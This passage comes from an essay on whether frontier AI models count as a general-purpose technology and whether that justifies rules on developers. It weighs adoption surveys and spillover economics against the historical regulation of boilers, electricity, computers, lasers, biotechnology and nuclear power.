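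The surveys also cover more than frontier models. Until October 2026 the Census question gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm that used only an old transcription program could truthfully answer yes. Baily and colleagues acknowledge that few of their indicators isolate generative AI, though they think the timing of the increases is consistent with generative AI being the cause. The 24.6% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of businesses that knowingly use frontier models.

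### What people use chatbots for

Chatbot records provide more direct evidence about frontier models. Baily and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers sorted millions of conversations with Claude into roughly 3,500 work tasks from a US government database of occupations. Baily and colleagues then compared each occupational group's share of the conversations with its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most overrepresented in the conversations, followed closely by scientists. The arts and media, architecture and engineering, and teaching were also overrepresented.

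Occupations that make up the other 87.6% of employment had a share of conversations roughly equal to or below their share of jobs, so use is concentrated in about an eighth of the workforce. The data also come from one company's chatbot, whose users may do more programming than most. But even the occupations that use it heavily do very different work, such as programming, teaching and design, which is already more varied than the uses of screws. The third criterion requires many different uses, but they don't have to be evenly spread.

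People also use chatbots outside work. In a Pew poll that Baily and colleagues cite, 64% of American teenagers had used one, and more than half of those users had done so to look things up and to get help with schoolwork.

*Position* shows why a sceptic could reasonably have expected less. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without special training, but it often did them worse than a specialised system. Rogers and Luccioni cite a set of language tests on which GPT-3 scored 71.8, while RoBERTa, an older model with extra training for the tests, scored 84.6. A company that needed only one task done was often better off with a specialised model. When they first published their paper in 2023, fewer than 4% of businesses reported using AI in response to the Census Bureau's new question. Their caution about calling language models a general-purpose technology was reasonable then, but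 the evidence on use has since changed.

Ready-made products account for part of the change. People used OpenAI's earlier models mainly through programming tools or a test website until late 2022, when ChatGPT let them use a model through ordinary conversation. Other companies have since built models into office software and agents that book medical appointments or submit insurance claims. A business can now use one model for several tasks without training it for any of them.

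### Two verdicts on generative AI

The OECD study *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025) tests generative AI against three criteria: pervasiveness, continuous improvement, and the ability to spawn other innovations. It concludes that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three and has considerable potential to qualify as a general-purpose technology, but warns that productivity gains may take time.

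*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same list, with wide adoption in place of pervasiveness, and explains why each condition matters. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces installed it, but productivity growth returned to its old rate once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and prompted firms to redesign their factories. Adoption affects the size of the gain, and continued improvement and further inventions make it last.

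In 2025, the group found "substantial evidence" that generative AI qualifies. In the abstract of their 2026 update, they report only "suggestive evidence", but in the conclusion they find strong evidence that generative AI has the potential to qualify. Their wording became more cautious even though adoption grew between the two papers. They also call it an open question whether firms will reorganise as much as a true general-purpose technology requires.

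Neither list includes variety of use as a separate criterion. "Pervasiveness" and "wide adoption" could both describe a technology that every industry uses for the same purpose, so meeting the criteria on either list does not show that a technology meets Lipsey and Carlaw's third criterion. The chatbot records provide the missing evidence of varied use. Both groups were also trying to predict growth. Their conclusion that generative AI may raise productivity for a long time is useful to a finance ministry, but it does not help a safety regulator decide which companies to inspect.

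### Deciding before the evidence is in

Both verdicts are about potential because the second criterion requires that a general-purpose technology "comes to be" widely used, which nobody can observe until it has happened. Unlike historians, who can wait, legislators usually have to decide much earlier.

The delay can be very long. Engineers had the transistor and the basic principles of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists credit to information technology came some fifty years later, as Baily and colleagues note. Inventors built important dynamos in the 1860s, but electricity had its first large impact in the early twentieth century, according to the list of general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues adapt from the 2005 book. A legislator in 1950 could only have guessed whether the computer met the second criterion.

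If regulators wait until the technology clearly qualifies as general-purpose, thousands of firms will have built their operations around it, and a new duty on its suppliers will disrupt all of them. Any harm that the duty would have prevented will also have had years to occur.

Firms predict their own AI adoption quite well over short periods. The Federal Reserve found that at the beginning of 2025 around 9% of US firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June matched those plans. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of businesses expected to be using it within six months. The figure for early October was 24.6%, slightly above that range.

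A law on developers may take years to pass and then stay in force for decades. Legislators would need to predict how many firms will use frontier models and what they will use them for, and surveys of current plans can't reveal those future uses. An economist can take nanotechnology off Lipsey's list if it never fulfils its promise, but legislators who guess wrong impose needless costs on companies or leave a powerful technology without rules.

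Uncertainty about the future is not in itself a reason to do nothing. Governments build flood defences in advance because they can estimate the damage a flood would cause and know that a wall would hold the water back. A forecast that frontier models will be in every office by 2035 includes no estimate of damage and no indication of who could prevent it.

On the evidence of late 2026, foundation models easily meet the criteria of scope for improvement and many different uses. Wide use across the economy is well under way, though most of it is still light. These criteria don't measure harm. Spreadsheet software also improved for years and found uses in every industry, and few people would consider that a reason to require its makers to have a license.

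## Are the spillovers in the criteria a reason to regulate?

The last of Lipsey and Carlaw's four criteria requires many spillovers. Most of the spillovers they count are usually welcome, and are a different kind of effect from the ones economists often cite to justify regulation, which fall on people outside a transaction, as a factory's smoke falls on its neighbours. The similarity makes this criterion look more like a reason to regulate than the other three.

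### Complementarities and externalities

In *Externalities, technological complementarities and sustained economic growth*, Carlaw and Lipsey (2002) called the effects they had in mind technological complementarities. Lipsey gives the vacuum cleaner as an example. Electricity made it possible, whereas nobody could have attached a steam engine to a carpet sweeper. The manufacturer pays for the motors, and the householder pays for the machine and the electricity.

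A harmful externality falls on outsiders. A factory's smoke makes the neighbours cough, but the owner doesn't have to compensate them, so the factory produces too much smoke. A tax, a right to compensation or a limit on emissions can correct this. The vacuum cleaner creates no similar problem for a government to correct.

However, the 2002 definition does not require the effect to be good. As Bekar and colleagues restate it, it covers anything people do with their own technologies that affects the value of other people's. Language models have made some older translation software less valuable, which counts as a spillover, but governments rarely protect companies from better products. Other spillovers are much worse. Lipsey's account of bronze includes the start of more or less continuous organised warfare. The criterion counts even harms this terrible together with the benefits.

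The two effects can come from one model. Suppose a developer releases a model that can follow a conversation between a doctor and a patient. A small software company uses it to build a program that listens to consultations, writes the notes and warns about dangerous drug combinations. The company could not have built the program without the model. This is a technological complementarity, and the developer, the software company and hospitals that use the program all gain from it.

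Now suppose the model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. The program copies the error into the notes, and a patient gets the wrong drug. The patient never chose the software and may not know it exists. If the patient can't get compensation, nobody in the supply chain pays for the injury, so everyone in it will spend too little on preventing the next one. This is a harmful externality. If the patient can sue the hospital, and the hospital can recover the money from its suppliers, the cost of injuries will enter the price of the software and the externality will shrink, even though the injury is just as bad.

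Complementarities and harm can occur independently. A program that never made a mistake would have just as many complementarities with other technologies. A faulty infusion pump has one use and leads to no further inventions, yet it can injure patients just as a faulty program can. The number of new products a technology makes possible is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will hurt.

### How much invention has AI set off?

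Patent counts are one common measure of follow-on invention. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports OECD figures for generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 across more than 21 areas of application. Software had 32,780 patents, life and medical sciences 5,994, business solutions 5,473, and banking and finance 1,420. The spread suggests that inventors in many fields have found uses for the technology. But the series ends with ChatGPT's first full year, so it is weak evidence about today's frontier models.

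Baily and colleagues use an index of AI-related patents from the US Patent and Trademark Office. It began climbing in 2018 and has stayed 50% above its earlier level since 2019. They connect the rise with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. However, US patents usually take about two years to issue, so inventors must have filed many of the 2018 patents before that paper appeared. Patents in the areas closest to generative AI, such as language and vision, have risen further, which fits their explanation better.

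The bigger problem is that the index counts inventions in AI, whereas a spillover is an invention that AI makes possible for someone else. If a metals company uses AI to find a new alloy, its patent may not mention AI at all.

Baily and colleagues also searched companies' conference calls for terms such as "machine learning" or "generative AI" within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover". The number of public companies with a match jumped to about 60 a quarter in 2023. This comes closer to measuring the use of AI for invention. But the search would also count a company whose executive mentioned investing in AI research, even if the company was not using AI to invent anything else.

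For science, the evidence is mostly examples. Baily and colleagues describe AI as a possible "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive, as the microscope did. Materials scientists use machine learning to predict the properties of new alloys, so they need fewer laboratory experiments. Generative models can fill in imperfect images from telescopes. Other researchers can build on OpenAI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems. *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship* (Calvino, Reijerink and Samek, 2025) discusses how AI can speed up research and make it easier to start a business, but finds gaps in the research on AI's long-term effects on firms.

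New products are the most direct evidence of spillovers. Baily and colleagues list ChatGPT, Google's NotebookLM (which turns documents into interactive discussions) and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, but each developer built its product on its own model and can keep much of the gain. The 2002 definition concerns effects on other people's technologies, so better examples are Apple's addition of ChatGPT to its Siri assistant and the legal products that other companies have made by fine-tuning OpenAI's models.

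These products make it likely that frontier models meet the fourth criterion, though nobody has a good estimate of the total. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* predicts that follow-on invention will be an important source of future productivity gains. It may come slowly in some industries. Baily and colleagues cite Bresnahan's observation that the firms that adopted AI were mainly those that needed little further invention to use it, such as companies that had been digital from the start.

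### Why the market may produce too little

Economists conclude from beneficial spillovers that governments should encourage the technology. The best-known version of this argument comes from the model in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 article, which Ruttan (2008) summarises in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*. In the model, one sector makes the general-purpose technology, and several application sectors invent things that use it.

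Let z be the quality of the general-purpose technology and Tᵢ be the technical level of application sector i. Raising either one makes it more rewarding to raise the other. But the technology's developers and the firms in the sector each consider only their own profit when they decide how much to invest.

Suppose a developer could make its model better at reading medical scans for $10 million. The improvement would bring the developer $8 million in extra fees and would be worth another $6 million to the companies that build on the model. The total benefit of $14 million exceeds the cost, but the developer would lose $2 million, so it doesn't make the improvement.

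A software company could also build a new scan-reading program for $5 million. The program would earn the company $4 million and bring the model's developer another $3 million in fees. The total benefit again exceeds the cost, but the company doesn't invest because it would lose $1 million. Each decision not to invest also makes the other investment less attractive, since a better model is worth less if nobody builds programs that use it.

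Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this the "vertical" externality. They also describe a "horizontal" one between application sectors. When hospitals develop new uses for AI, the developer has more reason to improve its model, and banks then benefit from the better model. The hospitals have no reason to take the banks' gain into account. Both effects are externalities in the strict sense, but they are benefits that people fail to capture, so they lead to too little activity rather than too much, as smoke does.

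Changing the price does not solve the problem. If the developer charges more to capture the extra $6 million, software companies keep less of what they earn from their inventions and will invent less. If it charges less, it has less reason to improve the model. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that private returns fall short of social returns, both upstream and downstream, "under all plausible pricing rules".

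The usual remedies are public money and better coordination. Ruttan infers that governments need to invest in developing general-purpose technologies. He also describes a later model by Carlaw and Lipsey in which the government can tax consumers and the application sectors to subsidise basic research. Lipsey also favours consultation, in which officials and companies pool what they know, agree on the next advance to pursue and share the cost. Carlaw and Lipsey (2022), in *Industrial Policy*, argue that public-private cooperation produced virtually all major new technologies. Lipsey admits that governments have also had spectacular failures.

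The need to subsidise frontier developers now is less clear. In 2008 Ruttan thought private companies were unlikely to produce new general-purpose technologies because their investors were impatient. Private companies have since raised enormous sums to train frontier models. This boom doesn't refute Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, because the best level of investment for society could be higher still. But competition can push companies to invest too much, because part of what a developer earns from a better model is revenue taken from rivals, which is no gain to society. Baily and colleagues also warn that companies cannot reverse their spending on data centres and power plants if demand disappoints.

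The economic model might still support requiring developers to meet a minimum standard of reliability. Reliability is part of an AI model's quality, and a developer that stops its model from confusing drug names captures only part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend too little on reliability. A legal minimum is one possible remedy, as are public funding for safety research and contracts that reward developers for reliable models. The underinvestment result does not show which would work best. It also applies equally to a chatbot's speed, for which hardly anyone wants a legal minimum.

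### The cost of a mistake upstream

If the market produces too little of a technology, a rule that delays it or makes it more expensive can worsen the shortage. A medical regulator that mistakenly blocks a useful product harms patients, but a rule that mistakenly blocks an AI model also harms banks, schools and factories, which lose the model and anything they would have invented with it.

Lipsey's account of James Watt's steam engine shows how seriously a restriction on one technology, in this case a patent, could delay inventions that nobody has yet thought of. In the late eighteenth century, engineers realized that many new uses of steam required engines with higher pressure than Watt's. Watt opposed such engines as fatally unsafe, and his patent prevented others from developing them until it expired in 1800. Within two years, Trevithick in Britain and Evans in the United States had produced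 high-pressure engines, which delivered much more power for their weight. Lipsey says the patent held up the invention of the railway and the iron steamship. Some economic historians doubt that it mattered so much, and the story does not show that Watt was wrong about the danger.

Such losses are very hard to estimate in advance. Lipsey points out that when people attempt a major technological advance, they usually cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. A regulator in 1790 could not have included the railway in a cost-benefit analysis. Future harms are uncertain in the same way, so uncertainty is not a general argument for leaving a technology alone.

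The burden also depends on what the rule requires. A duty to keep technical documents would hardly affect a hospital that uses the model, but a licence that took a year to obtain could delay every product that needed the new version.

Correcting the harms alone may not improve matters, either. In the 1950s Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when several things keep an economy from being efficient, fixing one of them can leave people worse off. In the medical example, making the developer pay for every injury would encourage it to be careful, but could also discourage it from developing useful software that is already too scarce. A government could reduce this conflict with two policies, such as compensation for injured patients and research grants for new medical software.

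### Breadth raises the stakes on both sides

Supporters of model-layer rules reasonably reply that having no rule can do as much harm as having a bad one, because a technology that carries benefits to many sectors can also carry harm to them. The model that confuses drug names may also be used in the software of pharmacies and insurers. A model that helps a software company write a medical program can help a criminal write a program that steals medical records. The criminal's program counts as a technological complementarity under the 2002 definition, because the model made a new invention possible for someone else.

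This defeats any simple argument that a technology with many beneficial spillovers should be free of regulation, but it does not establish that a rule would help. Suppose a rule prevents harm worth h in each of n sectors and costs each sector c. Its net benefit is n(h − c), so the number of sectors changes the size of the result, but whether it is a gain or a loss depends on whether h exceeds c. Across 50 sectors, a rule that prevents $3 million of harm in each sector at a cost of $1 million produces a net gain of $100 million. A rule that prevents $1 million of harm in each sector at a cost of $3 million produces a net loss of $100 million.

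Breadth matters more when part of the cost is fixed. If testing a model costs F however many sectors use it, the net benefit is n(h − c) − F. When testing costs $20 million and each sector gains $1 million after its own costs, the rule is worthwhile with 50 sectors but not with ten. Wide use can therefore strengthen the case for a rule, but only if the rule already does more good than harm in each sector.

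The four criteria don't include the information a regulator needs to estimate h, which is how often the model's faults or misuse cause harm and how much of that harm a duty on the developer would prevent. Even without the duty, some of the harm might never occur, because downstream developers would catch the faults or the developer would fix them to keep its customers.

Inventions and faults also do not always spread in the same way. Trevithick could use general knowledge of how steam engines work without using one of Watt's machines, so a crack in a Watt boiler posed no danger to Trevithick's. Lasers have made new products possible in shops and hospitals, but a faulty barcode scanner has no effect on a surgeon's laser. A fault in an AI model can appear in many products at once if they all depend on that model. Whether they do depends on how companies supply and use the model, and a technology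 can have many spillovers without this shared dependence.

In the medical example, the cause of the error would matter more to a regulator than the number of inventions the model had inspired. If the model itself confuses the two drugs, the developer might find the fault with one test before release, so that each hospital would not have to look for it. But if the hospital has connected the program to an outdated list of its patients' medicines, the developer could test the model for months without finding anything wrong.

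## Were earlier general-purpose technologies regulated as technologies or by use?

The linking premise is that a technology meeting the four criteria should have its own rules. Governments have had many chances to act on that idea, because steam engines, electricity and computers all spread through whole economies.

Opponents of rules on AI models often cite the history of earlier technologies. Brian Williamson, a consultant who has advised telecom and technology clients, writes in an article for CEPA that steam, electricity and computing "were not regulated (though some applications were)". On this account, regulators dealt with particular dangers only after they became visible, and in the meantime the technologies raised incomes and life expectancy.

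Williamson also gives a reason to prefer laws about uses. If a law restricts surveillance by AI but not by human clerks, people can still do the same harm with clerks, and they may use a more dangerous human system in place of a safer AI one. Williamson would therefore write a surveillance law that covers both, rather than an AI law.

Whether the historical claim is true depends on what counts as an application. A rule about the brakes on passenger trains clearly regulates an application, while a rule about every boiler above a certain size, in any industry, regulates the technology, or at least part of it. A rule can be treated as regulating the technology if it would still apply when the buyer used the technology for something else. A model-layer rule for AI would meet this test, as do several rules on steam and electricity.

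### Steam

American steam regulation began with a single application, the river steamboat, whose boilers kept exploding. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, the first federal safety regulation.

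The duties fell on the boats' owners and masters. They had to have the boilers inspected every six months and open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. If a boiler burst, a court would presume negligence until the owner proved otherwise.

The 1838 act did little good. Inspectors had to say whether a boiler was sound, but the law set no criteria for deciding. Their only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could not tell whether a boiler was weak just by looking at it.

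According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven more explosions killed over 700 people in the eight months before Congress legislated again. The 1852 act covered only passenger steamers, but its boiler rules were far more exact than before. Inspectors now worked for the government. They had to test each high-pressure boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. The act limited new boilers of standard size to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch.

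The act also put duties on suppliers. Ironworks had to stamp their boiler plates with their name, the place of manufacture and the quality of the iron. Anyone who made a passenger steamer's boiler from unstamped iron had to pay $500. *Scientific American* printed the Treasury's notice to the ironworks under the headline *Manufacture of Boiler Iron*. A captain could hardly judge the quality of the iron in a finished boiler, but the ironworks knew how they had made it. So a law about one use of steam also regulated boiler makers and the ironworks that supplied them.

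Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions with the distance people travelled on western rivers and found that the 1838 act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 act, explosions fell from about 0.0079 per million person-miles in 1852 to 0.0022 in 1853, and the rate was the same in 1860. They estimate that if earlier trends had continued, it would have been 0.0095 in 1853 and 0.0037 in 1860. They attribute most of the improvement to the water-pressure test.

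Some of the fall may have had other causes. Pumps that kept water in the boiler while a boat was docked had come into wide use just before the act, and travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have helped more than regulation did. In the 1830s, a federally funded team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

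Congress may have had legal reasons for regulating only boats. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper on the two acts, describes serious doubts about whether Congress could interfere with private property and how far its power over commerce extended. Those doubts would have been stronger for a boiler in a hat factory than for one on the Mississippi, so the narrow scope of the steamboat laws is weak evidence that anyone thought steam should be regulated only in particular uses.

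Factory boilers were just as dangerous. One explosion in Manhattan in February 1850 killed more than 60 people, according to *George Herman Babcock*, a profile from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). States could regulate these boilers, and some did. A Maryland act, held in the Maryland State Archives, required yearly inspections of every stationary boiler of three horsepower or more, whatever the industry.

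The turning point for boiler regulation came in March 1905, when an old reserve boiler exploded in the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The blast and fire killed 58 people and injured 150, according to the autumn 2005 bulletin of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Massachusetts then adopted construction rules for boilers. These limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and included guidelines for rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. In 1914, ASME produced a national code that states could adopt as law.

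These rules apply to the boiler itself. The current Massachusetts regulations, *522 CMR* (2025), define an authorised boiler manufacturer as one that holds ASME's certificate, and the definition is the same whether the boiler will heat a school or run a laundry.

A rule on a technology can still treat some of its uses differently, as South Carolina's boiler law does. South Carolina was the last state to pass such a law, in 2005, after twenty bills in thirty years. Businesses that used pressure equipment had opposed the earlier bills. The law covers boilers in general but exempts some uses. For example, boilers in power generation and manufacturing are exempt as long as someone files an inspection report on time.

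Williamson is right about how American steam regulation began, but the boiler codes are a clear counterexample to the claim that regulators dealt only with applications. According to ASME's profile, rules based on its code were not adopted until 65 years after the Manhattan disaster, and thousands more explosions occurred in the meantime.

### Electricity

The British Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in 1882, before electricity was widespread. Thomas Edison's companies opened early public power stations in London and New York that same year. The act set the terms on which companies could supply electricity and allowed the government to make safety regulations for them. It also let a local authority buy out a supplier after 21 years. Investors stayed away, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years. Historians disagree about how much the act slowed the spread of electricity.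 If it did, the example supports Williamson's warning about premature laws, but the act's early date contradicts the claim that regulators took their time.

In the United States, insurers led the work on electrical safety because they were paying for the fires. In 1894 William Merrill opened the Chicago testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. In 1897 insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the National Electrical Code, which cities and states later wrote into law. The code sets rules for installing wiring so that it doesn't start fires or electrocute people. Most of its requirements are the same whether the wires power lights or machinery, but it adds others for some places, such as hospitals.

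Utility regulation is even broader. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity companies' prices and service, and most other states followed. These rules apply to the supplier of a general-purpose technology however its customers use it, so supporters of model-layer rules could reasonably cite them as a precedent.

But states regulated electric companies because they were monopolies. Running a second set of wires down every street would have been wasteful, so most customers had only one possible supplier, which could have charged them whatever it liked. States regulated gas companies for the same reason. Customers of frontier developers can often switch to a rival's model, so this precedent would apply to AI only if that competition disappeared.

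Williamson draws another lesson from the "war of the currents" of the late 1880s, in which Edison promoted direct current and George Westinghouse promoted alternating current. Both sides used publicity stunts, and Williamson concludes that competitors invent or exaggerate dangers. Edison's side also lobbied for legal limits on voltage, which would have crippled Westinghouse's business. Yet high-voltage wires did kill people. When one company asks for a rule that would hurt its rival, legislators have good reason to check the evidence of danger, but the danger may still be real.

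### Computers

Computers fit Williamson's description best. Lawmakers wrote rules about what people did with them. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 protected privacy by requiring organisations to get permission before they kept computerised records about people. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to break into certain computers. For decades no country had a general safety law for making computers, even though IBM dominated the market in the 1960s and would have been an easy company to regulate.

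Makers of early home computers did have to comply with one rule, on radio interference. The machines' circuits gave off radio waves that disturbed nearby television sets, so in 1979 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted limits, and manufacturers had to test their machines against them. The limits applied whether the buyer wanted to do accounts or play games.

The EU has since gone much further with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which requires manufacturers of most hardware and software products to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. Most of the act is not due to apply until December 2027. One flaw in a common piece of software can let attackers into every product that contains it. The act excludes some products that have their own security rules, such as cars and medical devices.

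This law is probably the closest precedent for a model-layer rule, since it deals with faults that spread through a supply chain. But concern about cyberattacks explains its timing much better than the computer's status as a general-purpose technology does. Bekar and colleagues say the computer was clearly a general-purpose technology by 1990, more than thirty years before the EU law.

### Lasers

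The United States regulated lasers as a technology before most of their uses existed. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. In 1968 Congress passed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act, after General Electric found that some of its colour televisions gave off too many X-rays. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the act to write a performance standard for lasers, which has applied to laser products made since August 1976.

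The standard requires manufacturers to classify each product by the laser light that can reach a person. Class I products are harmless in normal use. A Class IV beam can burn skin, and even its scattered reflection can injure an eye. Products in the higher classes need more safeguards, such as a key switch and warning labels. A fairly powerful laser sealed inside a printer can still be Class I, because the beam cannot get out.

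This rule depends on the hazard, so the FDA did not need to know how many industries would eventually use lasers. The manufacturer of a surgical laser also has to comply with the rules on medical devices. The laser's class indicates how dangerous the beam is, but not whether using it on a patient's eye will do more good than harm.

### Biotechnology

The US and the EU took different approaches to regulating genetic engineering. American regulation began with the technique itself. Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference in California worried that bacteria with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different sources, might escape and cause disease. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as experiments went on without the feared accidents.

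In 1986 the White House's Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided oversight among existing agencies, mostly under existing laws, on the view that a product's risks depend on what it is and how people use it. The FDA handles foods and drugs, the Department of Agriculture handles risks to plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides. A company that sells insulin from engineered bacteria has to show the FDA that the insulin is safe and effective, as it would with insulin from any other source.

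EU directives from 1990 cover organisms whose genes have been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Anyone who wants to release or sell such an organism must first assess its risks and get permission. The stated reason is that living things can reproduce and cross borders, so any damage may be irreversible.

Two very similar crops can therefore face different rules. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that plants made with newer gene-editing methods fall under the law. Plants bred by the older method of exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals are exempt because that method has a long safety record. The EU has since moved to loosen the rules for some gene-edited plants.

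Lipsey and Carlaw's list of general-purpose technologies includes biotechnology regardless of country, so their criteria cannot explain why the European Union regulated the technique while the United States regulated the products. The two disagreed about how much unknown risk the technique itself carried.

### Testing the premise

The table adds two cases to distinguish whether a technology meets the criteria from how it is regulated. The 2005 list of general-purpose technologies includes lean production but not nuclear power.

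| Technology | Meets the criteria? | Technology-level rule? | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Yes | Yes, on boilers | Explosions |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, on wiring and suppliers | Fire, shock and monopoly |
| Computers | Yes | Few until the 2020s | Radio interference, later cyberattacks |
| Lasers | Yes, according to Bekar and colleagues | Yes, on laser products | Injury to eyes and skin |
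| Biotechnology | Yes | EU yes, US mostly no | Possible irreversible harm from living organisms |
| Lean production | Yes, on the 2005 list | No | None |
| Nuclear power | Not on the 2005 list, though Ruttan includes it | Yes, on reactors and materials | Radiation and weapons |

Lean production is a way of organising work that Toyota developed after the Second World War. A factory keeps very small stocks, parts arrive just before workers need them, and anyone who spots a defect can stop the line. Hospitals and software companies have since adopted versions of it. No government has a lean production law, though governments should have one if meeting the criteria were enough reason to regulate a technology. They regulate working hours and product safety whether a factory is lean or not.

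Computers had identifiable makers and an enormous range of uses, but for decades those makers had few duties beyond those of any other manufacturer. This example avoids a possible objection to lean production, which is that nobody manufactures it, so a law would have no supplier to bind. Mokyr had a similar doubt about the factory system, which seemed to him too vague to count as a technique.

Legislators may have been wrong to leave lean production alone. Small stocks make supply chains fragile, as many factories found when parts ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a sensible response would be to require stocks of essential goods, such as certain medicines. It is hard to see what a general law on lean production would add to that requirement, and a defender of the linking premise would have to explain it.

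Nuclear power shows that a technology can need its own rules without meeting the criteria. Its main civilian use is to generate electricity, which coal, gas and wind can also do. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear materials under government control, and the 1954 act allowed private reactors under licence. The stated reasons were national security and public safety. A university needs a licence for a small research reactor, just as a power company does for a large commercial one.

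Ruttan, who uses a shorter set of criteria than Lipsey and Carlaw, does count nuclear power among the important general-purpose technologies of the twentieth century. The point doesn't depend on nuclear power, however, because the 1968 radiation law that covers lasers also covers microwave ovens, which nobody considers a general-purpose technology.

*Duties of board of boiler rules*, a section of the Massachusetts general laws, has the same board make construction rules for steam boilers and for the reactor vessels in nuclear plants. Steam boilers belong to a technology on Lipsey and Carlaw's list of those that transformed the economy, and reactor vessels do not, but both hold a dangerous amount of pressure.

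### The reason was usually a dangerous part

In most of these cases, lawmakers regulated the technology itself because one part of it was dangerous in much the same way wherever people used it. Boilers burst in shoe factories and on steamboats, and bad wiring can burn down a theatre or a house. Lawmakers gave the duty of preventing these accidents to the people who make or install the part, because they can usually do so more easily than the people who would be hurt.

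Wide use still affected how lawmakers wrote the rules. Massachusetts regulated boilers because they exploded, not because they were widely used, but their wide use was a good reason to write one code for every industry instead of separate codes for shoemakers and laundries.

This also answers part of Williamson's argument for technology-neutral law. Neutral rules work well for harms that people can cause with or without the technology, such as unlawful surveillance, but badly for boiler explosions, because a rule requiring steam pressure tests can't apply to a water wheel.

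Some technology-level rules do not fit the pattern, because the government feared what people would do with a technology that worked as intended. England's Parliament passed the Licensing Act of 1662 to stop seditious books by controlling printing, which is also on Lipsey and Carlaw's list. Even a carpenter who built a printing press or a smith who forged its ironwork had to notify the printers' guild first. The act lapsed in 1695, and few people today would support reviving it.

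The United States also restricted exports of fast computers, because foreign governments could use them to design nuclear weapons. The rules set limits on computing speed, but ordinary computers kept reaching those limits. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a consumer desktop, was fast enough to need an export licence for many countries, and the government soon raised the limits.

These controls show that governments sometimes regulate a general-purpose technology at its source to prevent misuse. In both cases they were worried about a particular misuse, and the technology's many harmless uses made the controls harder to justify. Anyone who cites these controls as a precedent for AI rules would need to identify the misuse of AI they want to prevent and show that controlling supply would prevent it.

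### Where AI is different

AI has spread much faster than these technologies did. About a quarter of American businesses were using some form of AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. Steamboat regulators had decades to learn from accidents that each affected one boat. A faulty model can reach millions of people in a day, so waiting for disasters before regulating could do far more harm than it did with steam.

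An AI model can also be faster to correct than a boiler was to replace. The Grover factory kept its old boiler for about fifteen years, even after buying newer ones. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every customer at once, but cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

The biggest difference between a boiler and an AI model is that the model can acquire new uses after its sale. A downstream developer can fine-tune it or connect it to a company's payment system, and it may then be able to do harm that was impossible when the original developer tested it. Users also find new ways to apply a model that nobody has altered. When an owner moves a boiler from a mill to a laundry, it still holds steam, and the inspector still has to find out whether it will burst. A single test before sale is therefore likely to reveal less about a model than about a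 boiler.

Regulators also need to know what to test for. A law that only told developers to make their models "safe" could easily repeat the mistake of the 1838 steamboat act, which required inspections without prescribing a reliable test.

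## What follows if deployers and users choose the uses?

Lipsey and Carlaw's third criterion, that a technology has many different uses, leaves out who chooses those uses, who can foresee them and who can stop them. A penknife with thirty tools and a coil of rope would both meet it. But the knife's manufacturer chose all thirty uses and can test each one, while a rope maker doesn't know whether a customer will tow a car or hang a swing. This is where the criteria fit regulation worst, because a legislator who has to give someone a duty can't ignore these questions as a growth theorist can.

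Several writers hold that because deployers and users choose what to do with an AI model, the law should regulate them rather than the model.

### Motors, hammers and emails

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who has a stake in several AI start-ups, made this case to the US Senate in December 2023. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he calls AI a general-purpose technology and compares it with Nikola Tesla's electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. Regulators can work out what might go wrong with a blender, but they can't do the same for a motor that could be used in anything.

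Ng was objecting to rules that pick out AI models by the amount of computing used to train them, as a White House order had recently done. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone. Ng would regulate the device and the drone. Similarly, Ng says, small and large models can both give bad medical advice.

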